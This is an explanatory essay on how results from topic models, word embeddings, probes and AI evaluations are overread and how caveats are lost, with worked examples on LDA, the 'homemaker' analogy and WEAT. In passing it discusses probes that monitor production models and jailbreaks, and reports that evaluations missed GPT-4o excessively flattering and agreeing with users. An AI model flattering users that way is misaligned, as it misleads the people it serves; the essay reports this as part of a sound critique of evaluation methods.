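# Why findings from AI analysis tools are overread, and how their caveats get lost

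## What do these tools report, and when is a finding overread?

An AI analysis tool is a method that turns a body of text, or the workings of an AI model, into something a person can read, such as a word list, a heat map or an accuracy score. Researchers depend on such tools because nobody can read a million newspaper articles, and the inside of a language model consists of billions of unlabelled numbers. A finding is a result from one of these tools or from an evaluation, together with the claim someone makes from it. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A caveat is a stated limit on what a finding supports. Some findings have several caveats, while others have none because the people who built the tool or ran the study never wrote any.

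Readers overread a finding when they draw a stronger or broader conclusion from it than its evidence supports. These readers can be researchers in other fields, journalists, officials or auditors, and a tool's builders sometimes overread their own results. Topic models, word embeddings, saliency maps and probes have all given people many chances to overread.

### The four tools

A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. Given several decades of newspapers, it might produce one group containing "court", "judge" and "appeal" and another containing "flood", "river" and "rain". It also estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. The groups come without names, so a researcher reads the words and labels the groups "law" or "weather". Historians and political scientists use topic models to study what a large body of text is about and how its subjects change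 over time.

A word embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that represents a word. Software learns the numbers from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers can then measure the distance between any two words. Engineers use embeddings in search and translation systems. Social scientists use the distances as a record of associations in the text, such as whether the name of an occupation is closer to "he" or to "she".

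A saliency map marks the parts of a single input, often a photograph or a medical scan, that a method scores as important to a model's output. It is usually a heat map laid over the image. Developers use these maps to check whether a classifier that labels a photo "dog" responds to the dog or to the grass behind it.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property out of a model's activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer. To build one for sentiment, a researcher feeds the model sentences labelled positive or negative, records the activations at one layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. The probe is then scored on its accuracy, and if it does well on new sentences, sentiment is decodable from that layer. Probes are used mainly in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models, but companies use them too. *Causality is Key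 for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses a paper on probes that Google built to monitor its Gemini models in production.

### Three strengths of claim

An experiment can support a weak claim without supporting a stronger one about the same thing. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using a scheme that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about causes. The weakest claim is that two things occur together, a stronger one is that changing one changes the other, and the strongest is that a particular outcome would have been different if something else had been. Their running example is a chat model that refuses some requests and answers others.

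Observation is enough to establish that refusal goes together with certain activations. A researcher runs the model on many prompts, notes which ones it refuses, and trains a probe to predict refusal from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, refusal is decodable from that layer. The result does not show that the layer computes refusal, or that the model "represents" refusal there. The probe would score just as well if an earlier layer responded to something else in the prompt, such as violent vocabulary, and influenced both the layer under study and, by a separate path, the refusal itself.

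To show that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers have to edit them and compare refusals with and without the edit. They can overwrite the activations with values from another run, set them to zero, or add a fixed pattern to them. A clear difference shows that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this point is *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts of the network may also be able to produce refusals, or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals).

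The strongest claim concerns a single case, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse one specific prompt that jailbroke it. An average effect can't establish this, because an edit that raises the refusal rate from 40 to 90 per cent across a test set may still do nothing on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues set out three steps, in which the investigator infers from the recorded run whatever else fixed the outcome, makes the change, and then works out the new output while holding everything else as it was. Ordinary activation edits, they argue, perform only the second step, and an edit from outside can also disturb how later layers process their input, so the effect may reflect how someone made the edit. These objections may matter less when an investigator has all the network's weights and can repeat the exact run, since rerunning the jailbreak with the edit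 in place seems to come close to answering the question. The answer still covers only one prompt, and extending it to another takes further evidence.

### Four ways to overread

Some readers treat a summary as a measurement. A topic model, for example, groups words that tend to appear together, and a person might label one group "law". A historian might then plot that group's share of the text from 1990 to 2020 as the attention newspapers paid to law, without anyone checking that the articles people would call legal are the ones that score highly. Joshi and colleagues cite topic models as a case where labels impose meaning on arbitrary clusters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the general fault as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the one the claim is about.

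Readers mistake a correlation for a cause when they go from "a probe can read refusal here" to "the model uses this to refuse". Causal evidence can also be overread, because people soon assign a named role to a part of the network that affects behaviour. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a stricter standard for attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. Under this standard, researchers should not assign a head a named role without interventions matched to that role, even if the head carries decodable information and removing it changes the model's behaviour in a way they can reverse.

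Refusal research also shows how a local result can be mistaken for a general one. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, where a direction is a particular pattern across a model's activations. The title has no qualifier about which refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the wider reading by computing a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals. The directions differed, and those for safety and content-policy refusals were more like one another than like those for refusals where the model lacked the ability or the request was too vague. But pushing the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much, which the paper attributes to a shared core plus parts specific to each category. The single direction was therefore a real finding,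 but applying it to every kind of refusal was an overreading.

A finding is also overread when a reader takes "nothing was found" to mean "nothing is there". *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes an example from the open model OLMo-3. The tool scored how far a given direction lay within the part of the activations associated with moral content, measured just before the model begins its reply. A low score for the refusal direction would have looked like evidence that refusal and moral content were separate. But directions already known to carry moral content scored only 0.40 to 0.47 at that position, while 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. The tool gave no error message, only plausible numbers. A tool that misses what is known to be present cannot show that something else is absent. The evidence comes from one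 research programme on four models, but this reasoning does not depend on the sample.

Evaluation results can be overread in the same way, and the stakes are higher. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that risks may still be high when testers who deliberately attack a model find none, particularly if the testers had limited access or resources. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that a model may also fail a test and still have the ability being tested. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and the worst behaviour that testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. It gives the example of OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025, which reportedly missed how excessively GPT-4o flattered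 and agreed with its users. Some developers have read such results correctly. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards.

### Validation and the control comparison

Suppose someone buys a metal detector to look for coins on a beach. They bury a few coins to see whether the detector beeps over them, and dig wherever else it beeps to see whether it has found a coin or a bottle cap. Validation means checking in this way that a tool's output measures what people say it measures. The owner also sweeps a patch of sand that holds no metal. This is a control comparison, which shows how much a tool finds when it should find nothing. If the detector beeps five times over the clean sand, five beeps elsewhere on the beach mean very little. In Reblitz-Richardson's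 study, the moral directions were known to be there, like the buried coins, but the tool missed them.

In the best-known control comparison in brain research, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The analysis of such a scan divides the image into as many as 130,000 small volumes and tests each one for activity. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, that many tests would produce about 130 false alarms. The analysis showed activity in the salmon's brain and spinal cord, which disappeared when the team corrected for the number of tests. Improbable Research's *Statistics lessons from a dead salmon* (2025) recounts that the project aimed to highlight the need for this correction. When the team first presented the work in 2009, between 25 and 40 per cent of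 published studies using the method reported no correction. By 2012 the figure had fallen to about 10 per cent, according to a Scientific American blog post from that year, *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*.

The AI equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomised copy of the language model BERT and looked for sentiment in its activations. They found correlations, and a simple probe predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. Random weights scramble a sentence without erasing it, so a probe can still detect traces of the wording. Its score then reflects the text and the probe more than anything the network has learned. The standard correction removes the correlations, but false findings are harder to catch when an effect is large compared with chance and no larger than the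 effect in a random network. Méloux and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which saliency maps, probes and several newer methods produced plausible-looking explanations of random networks. Comparing a finding with random networks takes only twenty randomised runs for a conventional test of significance.

### Dismissing a sound result

People also make the opposite error and use a caveat to dismiss a sound result. Some took the salmon study as proof that brain scanning is nonsense, but according to the Scientific American post, it was an argument for correcting the statistics. The New England Skeptical Society (2012) called some of the research reliable and a lot of it noise, and said readers should not ignore the whole field. Stricter statistical corrections also discard some real effects along with the false ones. Joshi and colleagues evidently expected people to use their survey of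 claim language to dismiss their field, because in the appendix that reports it, they ask readers not to cite it as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy.

A caveat matters when it bears on the claim someone is making. For example, a probe can decode information from a layer even if the model doesn't use that information. This is a serious objection to the claim that the layer computes refusal, but it hardly matters to a company that runs a probe as an alarm, because the alarm only has to predict well on the traffic it monitors.

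### From paper to decision

A finding usually starts in a paper, next to its method and any caveats. Other researchers cite it, often in a single sentence. A press release, news story or policy summary then restates it for people who won't read the paper, and eventually someone bases a decision on it. Researchers have studied what gets lost at individual steps, but the claim can also become stronger within the paper itself. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) distinguishes the literal claim in a sentence from the stronger one that a title, figure or press release implies. In its example from medicine, the same hypothesis could appear as "an AI system proposed a mechanism that a laboratory can test" or as "the system discovered a clinically validated therapy".

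Suppose a paper reports that the refusal probe can decode refusal from one layer on the prompts tested. A later paper cites it as showing that the model represents refusal in that layer. A news story then says scientists have found where an AI decides to say no, and an official who has read only the story accepts a monitor on that layer as proof that the model will refuse dangerous requests. Each rewording is small, and nobody has invented anything. Real decisions of this kind can involve a lot of money. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that risk assessments, which regulations and company commitments now require, determine whether developers can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

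## Do topic models measure what a body of text is about?

The most influential topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA. *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) presented it as a way to compress documents into short lists of numbers that software could still use to sort or compare them. Social scientists later treated the same numbers as measurements of what people write about. Much of the trouble with topic models arises because the numbers can be useful for sorting and comparing documents without accurately measuring what the documents are about.

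### How LDA works

LDA assumes a deliberately simple account of how someone writes a document, one that ignores word order. A topic is a list of every word in the vocabulary, each with a probability, so one topic might give "inflation" a probability of 1 per cent and "goalkeeper" almost nothing. The imaginary writer chooses a length for the document and then a mix of topics, such as 70 per cent topic A and 30 per cent topic B. (The Dirichlet distribution, which gives the method its name, is the formula for drawing these mixes.) For each word, the writer picks a topic at random in those proportions and then picks a word from that topic's list.

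The probability of a word w at any point in the article is therefore p(w) = Σₖ θₖ βₖ(w), where θₖ is topic k's share of the article and βₖ(w) is the probability of w in topic k. If "inflation" has a probability of 1 per cent in topic A and 0.1 per cent in topic B, its probability at any point in the article is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.73 per cent.

Real software has only the finished articles, so it works backwards to find the word lists and mixes that would make their text most probable. An exact solution would take too much computing, so the software approximates one. It produces two tables, one with the probability of each word in each topic and the other with the share of each topic in each article.

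The analyst makes several decisions that the software can't. They have to choose the number of topics in advance. They also prepare the text, usually by deleting very common words such as "the" and often rare words or people's names, and they name the topics.

### How large is the economy?

An invented example shows how much the number of topics can matter. Suppose a newspaper archive contains five kinds of vocabulary. Between 2010 and 2020, words about prices and wages stay at 20 per cent of the text, tax and budgets at 15 per cent and elections at 25 per cent. Words about housing rise from 5 to 15 per cent, and sport falls from 35 to 25 per cent. A historian runs LDA three times and labels one topic "economy" each time.

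| Number of topics | Vocabulary in the "economy" topic | Share in 2010 | Share in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Prices and wages, tax and budgets, housing | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | Prices and wages, housing (tax joins elections, and sport splits in two) | 25% | 35% |
| 5 | Prices and wages | 20% | 20% |

With three topics, the model assigns half of the newspaper's 2020 text to the economy, and coverage of the economy has grown over time. With five, tax and housing are separate topics, the economy's share in 2020 is a fifth, and its coverage hasn't changed. Every run is a fair summary of the same words. The historian could make the five-topic result match the three-topic one by adding tax and housing back in, but would then have to decide what counts as "the economy", which the software seemed to have already done.

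### A footnote about a name

Blei and colleagues qualified the word "topic" in a footnote on the fourth page of their paper. They use the word "so as to exploit text-oriented intuitions", but "make no epistemological claims" for topics beyond their usefulness in representing probability distributions on sets of words. They therefore do not claim that a topic corresponds to a subject anyone would recognise.

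Blei and colleagues were less cautious in the main text. They fitted a 100-topic model to 16,000 Associated Press articles and printed the top words of four topics, which they had named "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education". They wrote that the word lists seemed, as they had hoped, to capture some of the collection's underlying topics. The "Education" list begins with "school", "students" and "schools", but further down it includes "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti". Leslie Manigat and Henri Namphy were rival Haitian leaders of the 1980s. The model had combined schooling with Haitian politics in one topic, but the name covered only schooling.

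Their experiments tested whether LDA was useful, in line with the footnote. It predicted unseen text better than the older models they compared it with. In a test on Reuters news stories, a classifier that used 50 topic shares did about as well as one that used all the individual words, or better, with 99.6 per cent fewer inputs. Neither result requires the topics to make sense to a reader.

Most later users did want topics that made sense. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, sampled 50 studies from outside computer science that cited the 2003 paper and used a topic model on text. In 94 per cent of them, researchers used the model to find categories for people to read, and in 64 per cent they used topic shares to classify individual texts. A footnote about latent variables was unlikely to stop a historian from treating a list headed "Education" as a real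 subject in the texts, though the name was only one reason readers wanted more from the method.

### Asking people to find the intruder

Blei later helped test the assumption as a co-author of *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009). He and his co-authors observed that papers on topic models mostly displayed a few good-looking topics or simply asserted that topics were meaningful. They ran what they describe as the first validation of that assumption with human subjects, using LDA and two related models on New York Times and Wikipedia articles.

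In the word intrusion test, people see the five most probable words in a topic, mixed with one that is improbable there but probable in another topic, and try to pick out the intruder. In a set such as "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", they spot "apple" at once. If the topic's words have nothing in common, they can only guess. One Times topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven out of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words.

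The topic intrusion test checks how well a model's topics match the documents. People read an article's title and first few sentences, then see four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the article's most prominent topics according to the model, and people try to pick out the fourth, which is an outsider. The test was easy for a Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, and hard for the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

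With LDA's topics, people found the intruding word roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent by guessing. Surprisingly, the model that best predicted unseen text generally had the topics people found hardest to recognise. Developers had been choosing between models on that predictive score, which did not measure how readable the topics were. The study covered only three models and two collections, and for LDA the match between topics and documents hardly changed with the number of topics, so it does not establish that better prediction makes topics worse. Chang and colleagues concluded that their results support using topics to explore a collection, which is a more modest use than measuring what it is about.

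Shadrova (2021), in *Topic models do not model topics*, is much harsher. She argues that the method does not capture topics in the sense of themes or content, and that its output makes it easy to see patterns in noise and to prefer the ones that fit what people already believe. The intrusion results count against the strongest version of this argument, because people could not find intruders so reliably if the word lists were random. They don't rule out her other point, that a coherent word list may still fail to correspond to a concept a scholar would want to study. For example, a topic on legislation could be coherent and still miss half the articles about lawmaking.

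### Replacing people with a score

Having people look for intruders is slow, so developers turned to automatic coherence scores. The standard score measures how often a topic's top words appear near each other in a large reference collection, compared with what chance would produce. Suppose two words each occur in 1 per cent of ten-word stretches. If they are unrelated, they will appear together in about 0.01 per cent of stretches, and the pair scores 0. If they appear together in 0.5 per cent, the pair scores about 0.74, and if they always appear together, it scores 1. A 2014 study found that such scores tracked human judgements reasonably well for LDA and other models of its generation.

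Developers kept using the score for neural topic models, which produce rather different word lists. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, examined forty papers that introduced such models. All forty claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, and none reported a systematic human evaluation. Hoyle and colleagues therefore had at least fifteen crowdworkers judge each topic from LDA and two neural models. One neural model had by far the best automatic score. The crowdworkers were also better at finding intruders in that model's topics, but when they rated topics directly, they favoured LDA.

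To see how often the score misleads, the team repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as rival models. Even for the best automatic measures, about a fifth of the significant differences did not appear in the human judgements. For the standard score, the share was 31 to 48 per cent, depending on the texts and the task.

Part of the explanation is that the score tends to be high for obscure vocabulary. A topic made of stock-market abbreviations such as "otc", "rev" and "qtr" scored very highly because those strings nearly always appear together, but people rated it poorly. The human tests could also miss a coherent topic. Only 23 per cent of crowdworkers found the intruder in a topic containing "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "kitchen", which looks incoherent to a reader who doesn't know that the Times printed property listings. Judgements of a topic therefore depend on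 what the reader knows about the collection, which a single coherence number can't include.

A more basic requirement is that the same analysis should give similar results when repeated. In a 2022 paper, Hoyle and colleagues ran LDA and four neural models repeatedly with different settings and found LDA considerably more stable. Its topic on storms kept nearly the same top words in every run, while one neural model's changed from "tropical, storm, hurricane" to terms that only a meteorologist would use. They also checked 35 recent papers on new neural models and found that none had compared stability.

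### When a topic becomes a variable

Political scientists often go beyond exploration and put topic shares into a statistical analysis. The scholars who brought the method into the field insisted on checking it first, and in 2013 Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart summed up their advice as "validate, validate, validate". *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement* (Ying, Montgomery and Stewart, 2021) reviewed all 20 articles using topic models that three leading political science journals published between January 2018 and January 2021. In 13 of them, a topic was the outcome the researchers wanted to explain. Nineteen printed word lists, and more than half gave no other evidence of what the topics meant. Five reported a check designed for their own case. The other researchers may well have done checks they didn't report, but readers can't judge those.

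A topic's top words can leave its subject unclear. One of the topics that Ying and colleagues found in US senators' Facebook posts has the top words "health", "care", "access", "affordable" and "services". It could be about healthcare in general or about reproductive rights. Finding that women in Congress post more about healthcare would have quite different implications from finding that they post more about reproductive rights.

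To measure how much the label matters, the team fitted a 100-topic model to 163,642 of these posts and produced two sets of labels. Careful coders read the word lists and 50 posts per topic, while research assistants saw only the words. The careful coders called one topic "Student Loan/Debt", and the assistants called it "Economy". Crowdworkers read a post with four labels and picked the label that didn't belong. When all the labels concerned domestic policy, they succeeded 70.3 per cent of the time with the careful coders' labels and 49.0 per cent with the assistants' labels, against 25 per cent for guessing. When the odd label came from military or foreign affairs, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with either set. Labels based on word lists alone may therefore be good enough to separate broad areas of policy, but they are a poor basis for a claim about one domestic issue.

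Passing this test still doesn't make topic shares a sound measure. Ying and colleagues point out that their procedure doesn't show whether a rise in a topic's share from 10 to 20 per cent means the same as a rise from 40 to 50. Many analysts assume it does when they average shares or put them in a regression.

### Is there a standard to meet?

A 2025 review covered 789 studies relevant to the social sciences, published between 2004 and March 2022. In 76.7 per cent of those with substantive research questions, researchers inspected the model's own output, for example by reading the top words and judging whether they seemed plausible. They calculated error rates in only 22.7 per cent, usually by comparing the model's assignments with labels that people had given the same texts. Among studies aimed at improving the method, 38.3 per cent involved inspecting the output and 60.2 per cent involved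 calculating error rates.

These figures can't show how many researchers skip validation altogether, because the review included only papers that used a word beginning with "valid" in connection with the topic model. Among those papers, it found no sign of agreement on how to validate. The coders started with 445 differently described methods, and the variety of combinations had not narrowed over the last decade of the period.

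The reviewers answer critics who want a single standard by saying that an exploratory method can't have one. A model that is good for summarising documents may be bad for following a theme over time, and there is no one true set of topics to recover. They recommend choosing checks to suit the purpose and call neglecting validation the most serious error.

This argument is persuasive when someone uses a topic model to decide which files to read first, because reading them will expose a bad topic. It is weaker when a researcher reports that coverage of the economy rose by ten points. People can check that claim by reading a sample of the articles and marking which ones concern the economy, and the lack of a universal standard doesn't excuse skipping this check. Grimmer's own early work used another check. He reasoned that senators who chair a committee should talk more about its subject, and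 confirmed that his topics showed this before relying on them for anything less obvious.

### Speaking for the people who wrote the text

Readers can also mistake a topic model of people's own writing for a report of their views. In *Speaking on Behalf of*, Baumer and McGee fitted a 50-topic model to 31,976 posts from 46 blogs by parents of autistic children. One topic centred on "vaccine", "thimerosal", "mercury" and "safety". Most of its highest-ranking posts blamed vaccines for autism, and Baumer and McGee thought "anti-vax" was a fair label. But some posts in it defended vaccination as vital to public health. LDA groups texts by vocabulary, which people on opposite sides of an argument largely share. A reader who looked up a blogger's leading topic could therefore think the parent had written the opposite of what they did.

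Baumer and McGee worry about the authority this gives whoever presents the results. Parents' views carry weight in debates about their own children, and a summary of "what parents are saying" gains the same weight even if nobody has asked a parent whether it is right. Baumer and McGee write that researchers almost never check their interpretations with the people who wrote the texts. The stakes could be considerable, because arguments over what autism is can affect which services families receive. The study shows what someone could do with a topic model, but it does not document an agency that acted on one. The same problem would arise if officials summarised responses to a public consultation by topic and took a large topic for a widely held opinion.

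### Asking a language model instead

Researchers who want a measurement can now skip topic models and prompt a language model to score each text for a concept, such as "populism". Here the builders themselves present the output as measurement from the start. In *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), a team from OpenAI and Harvard, argue that social scientists can treat GPT as a measuring instrument, and they report checks of its accuracy and its agreement with people. Their software sends a standard prompt for every item and returns a spreadsheet. The paper lists uses such as rating speeches for populism and sorting court cases by subject.

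Evidence that a tool is generally accurate does not validate its use to measure a particular concept in a particular set of texts. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, looked for this more specific validation in eight leading journals. Among 2,143 papers published from 2022 to 2025, they found 27 that used a language model to measure a social concept, with 50 measurement tasks in total. Eight tasks had no reported validation. For 28 of the other 42, researchers checked only one aspect of validity, most often agreement with existing labels, which were sometimes doubtful themselves. In one case, the researchers compared the model with human judgements on 50 of 68,000 posts.

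For 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers gave the model a word or short phrase and no definition. One prompt asked for a 1 or a 0 to indicate whether a post was "offensive", without saying what counts as offensive. A topic model prints its word lists, so a reader can see that "Haiti" is listed under "Education", but a column of ones and zeros doesn't show how the model interpreted "offensive". Refusals can also distort the results. Some researchers discarded posts that a content filter blocked, and those may be the very posts that a study of offensive language needs.

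Licht, Sarkar and colleagues note in *Measuring scalar constructs in social science with LLMs* that language models handle numerical scales in idiosyncratic ways, so a speech that scores 8 for emotion is not necessarily twice as emotional as one that scores 4.

The papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed appeared between 2023 and 2025, and newer models probably label text more accurately. But even with a better model, nobody can tell whether the labels are right if the researcher never defined the concept being labeled. Researchers also can't rely only on putting the definition in the prompt, because an earlier study found that detailed definitions sometimes made a model's labels worse. Desai and colleagues want researchers to write the definition down mainly so that they can check the output against it. Researchers could easily have done some of the missing checks. One team used a language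 model to label headlines for four concepts but validated only the concept most central to its argument.

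## What do word embeddings show about social bias?

Researchers also use the distances between word embeddings to study prejudice in a body of text. The best-known finding is the analogy in the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). Embeddings do contain gender stereotypes, but this analogy is poor evidence of them because the software that produced it could not return "computer programmer" as the answer for "woman".

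### How software learns an embedding

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, one of the most widely used programs for learning embeddings. It starts by giving every word a list of random numbers, then works through a large body of text. At each word, it uses the current numbers to predict the neighbouring words, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the real neighbours more probable and some randomly chosen words less probable. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "patient" and "ward", so after millions of adjustments their lists become similar.

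Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The program picks up which jobs women usually do from the text, without being told, and it does more than count word pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", probably because writers tend not to state the gender readers expect. "Nurse" still ends up closer to "female" than to "male", because the program also learns from all the other words around it.

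### How software completes an analogy

To complete "man is to king as woman is to …", the software takes the numbers for "king", subtracts those for "man", adds those for "woman" and looks for the nearest word, which should be "queen". In general, for "a is to b as c is to d", the standard formula chooses the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c).

This invented embedding has three labeled numbers per word. The numbers in a real embedding don't come with labels. The target is programmer − man + woman, which equals (1, 4, 8).

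| Word | Gender (negative is male) | Person | Occupation | Cosine with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | −1 | 8 | 4 | 0.78 |
| woman | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0.80 |
| programmer | −1 | 4 | 8 | 0.98 |
| homemaker | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0.94 |
| carpenter | −4 | 4 | 7 | 0.84 |

The word nearest the target is "programmer", because "man" and "woman" have such similar numbers that swapping one for the other hardly moves the target. But standard software excludes the three words in the query as answers, so it returns "homemaker". The exclusion forces the software to give the woman a different job, but it does not explain why "homemaker" ranks above "carpenter". That depends on the gender numbers and, in a real embedding, on the training text.

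Bolukbasi and colleagues also devised a scoring rule of their own. It starts with two words, a and b, such as "she" and "he", and searches for pairs x and y that differ in the same direction:

S(x, y) = cos(a − b, x − y) if the distance between x and y is at most δ, and 0 otherwise.

They set δ to 1, for arrows of length 1, to keep the two words reasonably close in meaning. With "man" and "woman" as the starting pair and "programmer" as x, "homemaker" scores 0.98 in the invented embedding and "carpenter" scores −0.95. "Programmer" scores 0 because a word doesn't differ from itself in any direction, so this rule also excludes "programmer", the answer that treats men and women alike.

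### How the analogy spread

Mikolov and colleagues mentioned in 2013 that they excluded the query words from the possible answers. Bolukbasi and colleagues explained in Appendix A that the nearest word is often the query word itself and that the standard definition explicitly excludes it, but their introduction presents "homemaker" as the embedding's answer without this caveat.

*Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) lists places where gender analogies and others like them later appeared. The list includes three works from 2018: *Datasheets for Datasets*, an influential proposal for documenting training data; an article by Dan McQuillan calling for people's councils to oversee machine learning; and a comment in *Nature*, "AI can be sexist and racist", co-written by James Zou, one of the researchers behind the 2016 finding. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) dismissed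 such analogies as "party tricks" in *Lipstick on a Pig*, but they too repeated the homemaker analogy without mentioning the exclusion.

In a related but worse case from 2019, Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", but they had accidentally entered the query the wrong way round and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the mistake in later versions and reported other analogies. The president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed some of these in the opening speech of its 2019 conference. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the six analogies in the corrected version, a query word ranked above the reported answer in five of them.

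### What happened without the exclusion

Nissim and colleagues changed the software so that it could return words from the query, and reran the famous examples on the same Google News embedding. With the standard formula, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to …" gave "computer programmer". The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to …" changed from "nurse" to "doctor".

Concluding that the embedding is unbiased would also be an overreading. Without the exclusion, the standard formula's accuracy on an ordinary analogy test fell from 74 to 21 per cent, mostly because it kept repeating a query word, for example by completing "man is to king as woman is to" with "king". "Doctor" may therefore be no more informative than "nurse". Nissim and colleagues insist that embeddings do encode human biases and that the field should deal with them, but they object to using analogies as the evidence.

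The 2016 scoring rule also has problems. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept only the 50,000 most frequent words, which left out "computer programmer", at number 57,255, so they had to use the standard formula to produce the analogy in their title. When Nissim and colleagues applied the 2016 rule to "man is to doctor as woman is to …" with different vocabulary sizes and values of δ, the answers included "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" and "woman". A researcher can therefore get a shocking answer or a harmless one by choosing the settings.

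The 2016 paper itself contained better evidence. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations by how far they leaned towards "she" or "he", and asked ten crowdworkers to judge whether each was stereotypically male or female. The ranking and the judgments had a correlation of 0.51. The ranking was also similar in an embedding that a different program had learned from web pages, with a correlation of 0.81. Bolukbasi and colleagues also showed crowdworkers 150 analogies that their rule had generated. For 29 of them, at least half of the workers called the analogy a stereotype. This evidence doesn't depend on one striking word, but it is harder to fit in a headline.

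### A test of association

In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published a more systematic measure in *Science*, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. WEAT uses four lists of words. In one version, X is eight male names such as "John", Y is eight female names such as "Amy", A is career words such as "salary", and B is family words such as "wedding". Each name w gets a score:

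s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B.

If "John" has an average similarity of 0.30 to the career words and 0.22 to the family words, its score is 0.08. The effect size compares the two lists of names:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the names.

To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researcher divides the 16 names into two groups of eight in all 12,870 possible ways and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the original one.

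A significant result shows that male names are closer to the career words than female names are in this embedding. It doesn't show that the difference is large, because d depends on how much the names vary. If every male name scores 0.01 and every female name scores −0.01, d is about 2, its maximum. If the scores were 0.20 and −0.20, d would be the same.

Caliskan and colleagues used WEAT to show that text contains associations like those psychologists had measured in people. They also found that how strongly the embedding linked an occupation to women correlated with the share of women in that occupation. This check against outside data supports using WEAT to describe a body of text.

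The choice of words still matters a great deal. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) found that a literal Spanish translation of the test was misleading because most of its nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, and words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings. Separately, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports a 2019 proof by Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

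Word embeddings trained on small collections of text are also unstable, which matters most to historians and social scientists. In 2018 Maria Antoniak and David Mimno trained embeddings repeatedly on slightly different selections of documents from the same collection. The distances between words changed considerably, sometimes because of whether particular documents were included, and they changed more in smaller collections. Antoniak and Mimno advised researchers never to rely on a single embedding for such distances, but to average over many resampled versions. A historian who trains only one embedding on a few hundred letters could mistake the influence of a few letters for the attitudes of a period.

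### Removing the bias, or hiding it

Bolukbasi and colleagues also proposed a remedy. They combined ten pairs such as "she" and "he" into a single gender direction, g. For every word that should be neutral, they took its vector w, subtracted the part along g, leaving w − (w · g)g, and rescaled the result. "Nurse" was then exactly as close to "she" as to "he". The share of generated analogies that crowdworkers judged stereotypical fell from 19 to 6 per cent.

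In their abstract, they go further and say that applications can use the resulting embeddings without amplifying gender bias. They hadn't tested any application for bias, and they acknowledged that their main example, a search engine that ranks John's web page above Mary's, was hypothetical. In the body of the paper, they also warned that they had no reliable way to measure indirect bias, meaning associations between neutral words that arise from gender, such as the one between "receptionist" and "softball".

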